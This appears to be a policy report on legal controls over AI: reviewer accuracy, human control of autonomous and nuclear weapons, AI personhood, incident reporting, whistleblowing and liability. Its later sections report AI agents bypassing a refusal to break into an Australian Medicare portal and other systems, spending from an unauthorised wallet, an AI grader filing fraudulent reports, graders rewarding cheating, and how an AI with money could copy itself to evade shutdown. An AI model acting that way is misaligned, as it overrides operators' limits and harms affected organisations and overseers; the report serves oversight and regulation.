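With an error rate of 2 percent, the right-hand side is 49, so reviewers reduce errors only if they are more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. In the example they are 50 times as likely, so they barely help. Reviewers have to be more accurate to improve on a better system. If the developer reduces the error rate to 0.5 percent, the required ratio rises to 199, and the same reviewers would turn 50 errors a day into about 125.

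The agency could instead have the same five people review only the 1,000 cases in which the system's decisions are least certain. Suppose the system can flag these cases and they contain 150 of the 200 errors. The reviewers would then have 144 seconds per case. They might catch 80 percent of those errors and, because these cases are harder, wrongly reverse 2 percent of the 850 correct decisions.

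| Arrangement | Time per case | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review of all 10,000 cases | 14.4 seconds | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| Review of 1,000 flagged cases | 144 seconds | 120 | 17 | 97 |

The second kind of review halves the errors, but nobody looks at the other 9,000 cases. Those decisions are solely automated, so the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 if they significantly affect people. The agency might be tempted to go back to reviewing every case for 14.4 seconds so that it can claim a person was involved. That claim would be weak after the SCHUFA judgment, because reviewers who follow the system in 98 percent of cases are drawing strongly on it. Legislatures should not count every human click as a safeguard, because that would encourage agencies to use the less accurate kind of review.

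Counting all errors equally is a simplification. Wrongly refusing someone emergency housing does far more harm than wrongly approving a small payment, so an agency may reasonably accept many wrongful approvals to avoid a few wrongful refusals. It should then set a target for each type of error.

### Can oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules that require human oversight can do harm. He cited evidence that people often cannot perform the oversight these rules assign to them. Requiring it anyway gives false reassurance, which allows agencies to adopt systems that the public would otherwise find unacceptable. When something goes wrong, the employee who approved the decision is blamed instead of the people who chose and built the system.

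Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes overseers responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. The EDPS describes a British case from 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

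Human review may have value even if the reviewer catches few errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may have facts that no database contains, and may reasonably want a person to hear them. This is a good argument for appeals, where the reviewer has the applicant's account and time to consider it, but it does little to justify a 14-second check before the decision, in which the applicant takes no part.

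Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly recommends testing oversight and concludes that "human oversight should not be relied upon" where it fails to prevent harm.

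Testing also has limits. Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being measured, and a vendor could choose easy test cases. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a court could find that a reviewer deferred too much to a machine only if it knew what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. They note that views of what is correct or fair can change, and that for now only expert testimony can prove automation bias. People who have been harmed will rarely be able to afford such testimony.

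The law should therefore require deployers to produce the evidence. A regulator can check whether reviewers found 80 of 100 known errors without establishing what any one reviewer was thinking. But if the regulator lets an agency that fails the test keep running the system, Green's objection still stands.

### What a workable duty specifies

Oversight rules should require a minimum review time per case, which the deployer sets by timing competent people who review carefully. If a careful review takes five minutes, reviewing 10,000 cases in a day would take more than a hundred reviewers. An agency with five reviewers must review fewer cases or let the system make fewer decisions. The deployer should also report how long reviews actually take, using logs to check whether most approvals take only three seconds.

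Reviewers need more training than a general course on AI. They need to see errors made by the particular system they oversee, practise finding them, and learn soon afterwards which ones they missed. They should also decide some cases without the system's help, and the deployer should track their accuracy to see whether their skill is declining.

**Authority to refuse.** A reviewer must be able to reject an output without a supervisor's permission, and to pause similar decisions if she suspects they share a fault. The EDPS notes that people may fail to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. The law should therefore protect decisions made in good faith, and the deployer should not penalise reviewers for overriding the system more often than their colleagues do. Written guidance on when to override would meet the request professionals made to Gaudeul and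 colleagues.

To measure how well reviewers detect errors, the deployer should mix cases with known errors into the normal flow of work and remove them before they affect anyone. It should measure both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct decisions that they reverse, because either figure alone is misleading. The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate probably lies between 40 and 60 percent, but if they catch 10 of 20, the range is about 30 to 70 percent. Where the right answer is disputed, a panel that has not seen the system's output can decide it. If reviewers see only flagged cases, the panel should also check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

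A deployer should not be allowed to count human review as a safeguard when nobody can react in time, when reviewers lack the information to tell a right answer from a wrong one, or when measured results show that reviewers leave as many errors as they found. In these cases, the deployer could still use the system if it proves that the system is safe enough without review, for instance because of preset limits, regular checks for patterns of error and a real right of appeal. It must not do so if its case for safety depends on reviewers who cannot do the job, or if the law requires a person to make the decision.

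## Reserving decisions and legal powers for humans

A legislature can reserve a decision for people, so that a machine may supply information but its output has no legal effect until a person decides. Under a supervision rule, by contrast, the machine decides and a person may correct it. Courts already reserve judgments for judges. A clerk may research and draft a judgment, but only the judge can give it, and a judgment that the clerk issued alone would be void even if it were correct.

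It makes sense to reserve for humans the decisions that nobody can undo and the powers that would make an AI system harder to stop. The use of force is the case governments have debated longest. More recently, some American states have denied AI systems the legal status of a person.

### Meaningful human control

Autonomous weapons select and apply force to targets without human intervention. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. For example, a commander might send a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack any vehicle that matches the profile of a tank. She chooses to launch the drone, but its software selects the particular vehicle and fires, perhaps five hours later, when the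 crew may already have climbed out to surrender.

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to Liu and Xu, and by 2014 it was central to the UN talks. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have "meaningful" control. The United States objected that the term was subjective and ambiguous.

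Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined "meaningful human control" more exactly in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act if the way they decided on it is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would brake for a child is responsible for how she drives, but a driver having a seizure is not, because she cannot respond to a reason to brake.

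The tests of tracking and tracing, which the previous section applied to a hospital's ordering agent, come from this work. Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, and therefore to the facts that bear on them. The commander has a reason to destroy tanks that threaten her troops, and the law of war gives her a reason to spare a crew that surrenders. A drone that recognises tanks perfectly but cannot detect a surrender fails the tracking test.

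Tracing requires that the person who understands the system also accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A commander with half an hour's training may not understand how a drone identifies a tank. The engineer who does may have assumed that the army would use it in an empty desert. If neither knows both how the drone works and where the army will use it, the system fails the test, even though its makers and users together know everything they need to.

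Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so a weapon with nobody at the controls could in principle meet both. A weapon could also fail them even if an operator approves every target. This makes the account more useful than a rule that only requires a human "in the loop". However, the conditions do not specify how reliably a weapon must respond to reasons. They also won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a machine should never choose to kill a person, however well it chooses, because that view calls for an outright ban.

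### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets them add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a protocol. They last adopted a protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

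From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. That definition would include the commander's drone. In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

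The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a later draft from the summer. That draft would have prohibited using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. It also set out practical measures for human judgement and control, and required testing in realistic and variable conditions.

The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The other was a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The status of other objects can change more easily. For example, an army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers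 in the morning and return it to its normal route by the afternoon. A weapon that still classed the bus as a target would then kill civilians.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. States understood it differently a few days later, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair called the result monumental. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control.

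Another United Nations transcript, from shortly before the adoption, shows that some states thought they were conceding little. Turkey stated for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. A state with that understanding could accept the whole report without changing anything it does.

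The order of the words may matter too. The ICRC described the summer draft as requiring "human judgement and control", but in September Turkey and the chair spoke of control and human judgement. In the September wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government could argue that software may exercise the control. Drafters of national laws can avoid this by writing "human control".

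The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by describing an autonomous mode as a secondary feature.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine abstained. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a mandate to complete a draft protocol by 2028.

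The CCW's review conference in November did not adopt that plan. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

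The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward. It keeps the largest military powers in the discussion, which a treaty among willing states would not. But fewer states support binding rules than voted for the October resolution, which asked only for an "instrument". JURIST cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which found that 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Until states agree on one, the general law of war applies, and no treaty specifically requires human control of autonomous weapons.

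### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", and US officials have said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

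Under the directive, human judgement may therefore consist of deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets, without a person choosing each one. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. For the drone in the valley, an officer would have to justify six hours as reasonable, given how quickly the scene could change.

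The directive restricts autonomous weapons mostly through procedure. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. Weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack do not need this review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. That exception is sensible because a sailor could not approve each shot fast enough to stop a salvo of missiles. But the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

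### Nuclear launch decisions

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. China endorsed a similar principle in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other five nuclear-armed states, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, joined neither statement.

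The difference in wording matters because a leader may have only minutes to decide and must rely on what the warning system shows. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged that a satellite alert of incoming American missiles was false. The 2022 joint promise covers work like his, which informs the decision. The US-China statement covers only the decision itself, so a state could automate the warning and the recommendation and still claim to comply.

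Both statements are political commitments, and neither provides for inspection. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A statement of policy is easier to ignore than a prohibition, but it gives Congress grounds to question any programme that seems to depart from it.

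### Can an AI system be a legal person?

A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name. People and companies are both legal persons, which is why a company can own a building or be a defendant. AI systems can already do many of the same things in practice, but the law attributes the results to someone else.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. By contrast, Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be a natural person.

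In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. A person is therefore still legally accountable for the post, though voters may find it hard to tell who chose the winner of a contract.

The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and a bill in Ohio would add restrictions on AI owning property or holding company office.

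| State | Measure | Status | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | Enacted in 2022 | No legal personhood |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 | Enacted in 2023 | Excluded from the legal definition of "person" |
| Utah | House Bill 249 | Enacted in 2024 | Government bodies may not grant or recognise personhood |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Introduced in September 2025 | No personhood, property or company office |

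The three enacted laws list AI with animals and natural features, which suggests their sponsors were thinking as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes as about AI. The Ohio bill, as introduced, covers only AI. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from holding bank accounts or digital assets, and make owners or users responsible for the harm their systems cause.

### Why money and legal standing affect the power to stop

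An AI agent with its own money could rent computers, copy itself to them and pay people to do what it cannot. The copies could keep operating after its operator switched off the original. Legal standing would make the agent even harder to stop. If it owned its model weights, switching it off for good might count as destroying someone's property, and it could hire lawyers to seek an injunction. An operator can now cancel a misbehaving agent's server contract in an afternoon, but might have to win a lawsuit first if the agent were a legal person.

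An AI system without legal personhood cannot sue, but it may still be able to control money and companies. A program that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, even if the law does not recognise the program as a person. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that someone could set up a limited liability company, write its operating agreement so that software makes all the decisions, and then withdraw. The company would be an ordinary legal person with no human in charge. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this, but the bans on AI personhood in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah do not clearly prevent it.

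A law aimed at human control should regulate the accounts and companies an AI system operates, as well as the system's legal status. It could require each account and company to have an identified person who can freeze the funds and dismiss the system, and it could dissolve any company without one. Banks already check who owns and controls a business customer, so they could also check for this person. Wallets outside the banking system would remain hard to regulate.

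### The case for limited legal status

Some lawyers favour a limited legal status for AI agents because it would give victims a party to sue. When an agent causes damage, its developer may blame the deployer's instructions, the deployer may blame the model, and a court may find that neither was careless. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they cause. Maritime law offers a partial precedent, because a creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself and a court can seize it, even though nobody thinks the ship has interests.

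Companies could use legal personhood for AI agents to shield themselves from liability. If a company put a risky agent into a separate legal person with $100,000 in assets and the agent caused $5 million in damage, the victims would recover 2 percent and the company would keep its profits. Requiring a minimum level of insurance would reduce this danger, but a legislature can require the same insurance from the deployer without creating a new kind of legal person. Compulsory insurance on its own seems better because it compensates victims and leaves a human organisation with a reason to be careful.

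In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein suggest that AI systems with the legal right to make contracts, hold property and sue would gain more from trade with people than from conflict, and would have something to lose. This depends on the systems having stable goals that trade can serve. The same rights would also help a hostile system accumulate resources, and a later legislature might find them difficult to withdraw. Lawmakers who are unsure can wait, because they can still grant the rights later.

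### People who decide only on paper

A machine may in practice make a decision that the law reserves for a human. An officer who sees one recommended target and has twenty seconds to approve it legally makes the decision, but the experiments on reviewers in the previous section suggest that she will usually follow the recommendation. If the strike hits a wedding, she takes the blame, much as Ben Green warned about employees who approve an algorithm's decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone".

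Chiodo and colleagues also offer a way to detect the problem in a system's design. They model a joint decision as a program that pauses to consult a person, and count a consultation as "real" only if different answers could produce different results. Their example is a route planner for a driver:

- In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route, which the driver can take or ignore.
- In endpoint action, it offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one.
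- In involved interaction, it asks when and why she is travelling, adapts to her answers, and may suggest a train instead.

The officer who is given one recommended target is doing trivial monitoring. If she could compare several courses of action, she would have a real choice, though only among those the machine had selected. She would have more influence if she could question the evidence, add what she knows about the area and have the system search again. Chiodo and colleagues admit that this greater involvement makes the outcome less predictable, and argue that designers cannot avoid a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it.

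The model undervalues a veto because it does not count stopping the program as a result, yet for the people in the target area a refusal to fire is the most important result. Even a power only to refuse may therefore be worth reserving for the officer, provided she has her own evidence to base a refusal on.

Careful drafting can make it harder for a human to approve a machine's recommendation without really deciding. The law should define the reserved decision to include any earlier step that settles it in practice, much as the SCHUFA judgment treated a credit score as a decision. It should give the human decision-maker access to the underlying evidence as well as the recommendation, and require them to give reasons in their own words. A court could then set aside a decision whose stated reasons only repeat the machine's output.

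That remedy works for a refused benefit, because the agency can decide the case again, but it is useless after a missile strike. Rules on the use of force have to take effect before anyone uses the weapon. They must require approval of its design, limit its targets and the time and area in which it may operate, and give the officer enough time to say no.

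## Making failures known and making someone answer for them

A legal limit on an AI system protects people only if somebody notices when the system breaks it. The developer is usually best placed to notice, but it may prefer to say nothing. A public authority needs a definition of the events that companies must report, a deadline for reporting them, and staff who can act on the reports. Employees who speak up when their company does not need protection. The authority also needs to hear about near misses, where luck or a last safeguard prevented serious harm.

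Outsiders can detect some failures without the company's help. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* and listed 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. Conversations that users post online are among the easiest to collect, and have already revealed hundreds of incidents. But companies hold much of the most telling evidence, such as internal logs. Outsiders have little chance of spotting an agent that copies itself to other servers, for example, but a regulator with access to company data has a good chance of doing so.

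Their paper, dated 23 June 2026, says that nobody could test these methods on a real incident because none had been confirmed. Five days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal, but neither the company nor the government knew about it.

### Definitions and deadlines

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, so American developers mostly answer to state rules.

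| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police |
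| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Essentially the same, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also sets a 72-hour deadline from 2027.

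The American definition is too narrow to give early warning. If a model escapes from a test and spends a week on other companies' servers without hurting anyone, its developer may not have to report it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

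The EU code covers more, but its legal basis is uncertain. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). It defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A cybersecurity breach that causes none of these might not count. The European Commission's guidance includes such breaches, but it is not binding.

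Lawyers therefore disagree even about the best-known case, the break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins.

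The reporting deadlines in California and the EU code start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice the break-in until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. A reporting law should therefore require developers to monitor their agents, and the deadline should run from when a careful developer would have noticed the incident.

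### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate data on Australian health spending and drug subsidies. The site had denied the model some information, and nobody had asked it to get around the refusal. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model reached both public and non-public files. The government said the model accessed no personal information. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

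Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) draws on several news reports for the timeline below. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the breach to 18 July, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms it happened in June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
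|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
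| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

Australia learned of the breach after 84 days. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover it and almost four more to notify Australia by email. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have brought that notice about three weeks sooner, but only better monitoring could have shortened the eight weeks before discovery.

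OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The law can avoid this delay by requiring a short notice within days and a full report later. A two-line notice would have been enough for the agency to close the portal, as it eventually did.

The Australian side was also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the agency first asked for details 12 days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government. Each country needs a contact point for AI incidents that is always staffed and can bring in its cyber security agency immediately. It also needs the power to ask follow-up questions, which the AI Office has and British ministers are seeking.

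No AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. On the published facts, SB 53 did not apply, because nobody was hurt and no account mentions the model deceiving OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The EU code's five-day deadline might have applied if the breach counted as serious, but it is disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that never went on the market. Reports under SB 53 or the EU code would have gone to officials in California or Brussels. None of these rules requires a developer to warn the organisation whose system its agent has entered. Australia's data breach notification scheme covers personal information, which the agent did not access.

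The general criminal law on computer misuse could still apply. Albanese announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could be charged and how Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. Fischer and Presta think this requirement leaves no one clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. A legislature could close that gap by making it an offence to run an agent without reasonable precautions against break-ins.

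### The incidents OpenAI published

Over the same summer, OpenAI was slow to disclose another incident, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had revealed it. OpenAI said it had treated this incident as misalignment, meaning the models acted in ways their developer did not intend, and the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. It also said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting misalignment.

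On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues. By 16 October it had published 19 cases. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

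*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of the cases. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in the model's written reasoning. A second AI model, which graded the work, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In another case, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the October case, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation.

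This kind of grading failure can teach models to break rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argues that a model becomes more likely to cheat again if the grader misses the cheating and rewards the result. OpenAI later improved its grading and cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation.

The October case probably comes closest to SB 53's definition, because fraudulent reports could deceive the developer about its own tests. But OpenAI would have had to report it only if the deception was also meant to subvert the company's controls or monitoring and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The hospital data case raises the same questions as the Medicare breach. A small payment from someone else's wallet would hardly count as serious harm to property under the AI Act. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American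 definition.

European officials have also had trouble getting formal reports. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that in the incident known as RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

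OpenAI's reports give researchers and other companies useful details that no law required it to publish. But under a voluntary scheme, companies choose what to publish, and nobody outside them can tell how many cases are missing. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

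### Near misses and a broader definition

Misalignment that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm falls outside the EU code, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out. The wiki posts, for example, did little damage, but a regulator would want to know that a group of agents had taken over a website without permission.

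A better law would define an incident by what the AI system did, whether or not anyone was harmed. The developer would have to report promptly if an agent entered an outside system without permission, copied itself, or disabled or deceived a monitor. Lesser events and failed attempts could go into a monthly summary with counts and a few examples, because thousands of individual reports on trivial events might hide the important ones.

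Companies may fear that a report will be used against them in court. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A legislature could go further for near misses and promise not to fine a company for an event that it reports promptly, provided it fixes the cause.

Nanda Min Htin, a technology lawyer, proposes a central database of AI failures and near misses, modelled on the one the US Food and Drug Administration keeps for side effects of medicines. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the database would also help courts decide who was careless, because once a type of failure has appeared in it often enough, other developers can no longer call it unforeseeable.

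### The dismissals at OpenAI

An authority that relies on company reports also needs to hear from employees when those reports are missing or misleading. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) describes the dispute.

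OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

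It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A developer has good reasons to restrict sensitive information, since a leak could help someone steal a model or attack its safeguards. But a researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share some information, and if the policy is vague, the company can decide afterwards that the researcher shared too much.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees in this position. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes many safety researchers. These employees may disclose information if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company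 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

However, SB 53 protects only disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law might not protect the three if they were dismissed only for what they told METR, even if the information concerned a serious danger. They would have a stronger case if they had raised the same concerns with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but that is little help to an employee in San Francisco.

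Legislatures should extend whistleblower protection to employees who disclose information to accredited outside evaluators, at least when the information bears on the evaluation. The protection need not cover disclosing model weights or detailed attack instructions, which an evaluator can examine on the developer's own computers. It should cover employees who report a danger in good faith and turn out to be wrong, because nobody can be certain about such a risk beforehand, and an employee who waits for proof may speak up too late.

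### Fines

A company that hides an incident or breaks its safety commitments may have to pay a fine. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the AI Act's is 3 percent of yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue, and a 3 percent fine is $15 million. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 percent, and a 3 percent fine is $600 million. Several violations could bring a larger total fine in California, but the limit per violation does not rise with the company's revenue.

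Even the larger fine may not deter a company that expects to escape detection. Suppose the $500 million developer would save $2 million by hiding an incident and has a 10 percent chance of being caught. The maximum expected fine is $100,000 under California's limit and $1.5 million under the 3 percent rule, so hiding the incident pays in both cases. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make hiding it unprofitable. Doubling the chance of detection would halve the fine needed, so spending on inspectors and whistleblower protection can deter as much as a higher maximum fine. Some of the proposed bans would add prison terms for individuals.

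### Negligence and product liability

A fine goes to the state, while a lawsuit can compensate the victim. In most countries, a victim can sue for negligence if someone failed to take reasonable care and harm resulted. Htin uses a formula from American law, named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a monitor that would stop agents from entering outside systems costs $200,000 a year. If a developer without it has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 million in damage, P × L is $500,000, so the developer should have bought the monitor.

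AI makes these figures hard to estimate. Some medical systems find patterns in scans that no doctor can see. It would be practically impossible for a doctor to verify those findings, and the formula might excuse a hospital that did not try. Courts may also blame whoever was nearest to the accident. After the self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Uber settled with her family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

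Htin suggests presuming that a developer was negligent when its AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Victims would then not have to explain how a neural network failed. Texas already gives some protection from liability to developers who follow such standards. But a company might keep excellent paperwork and still run an unsafe system, so a court should treat compliance as evidence of care that a victim can rebut, for instance with the company's own incident reports.

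The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that its manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume it, as long as the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

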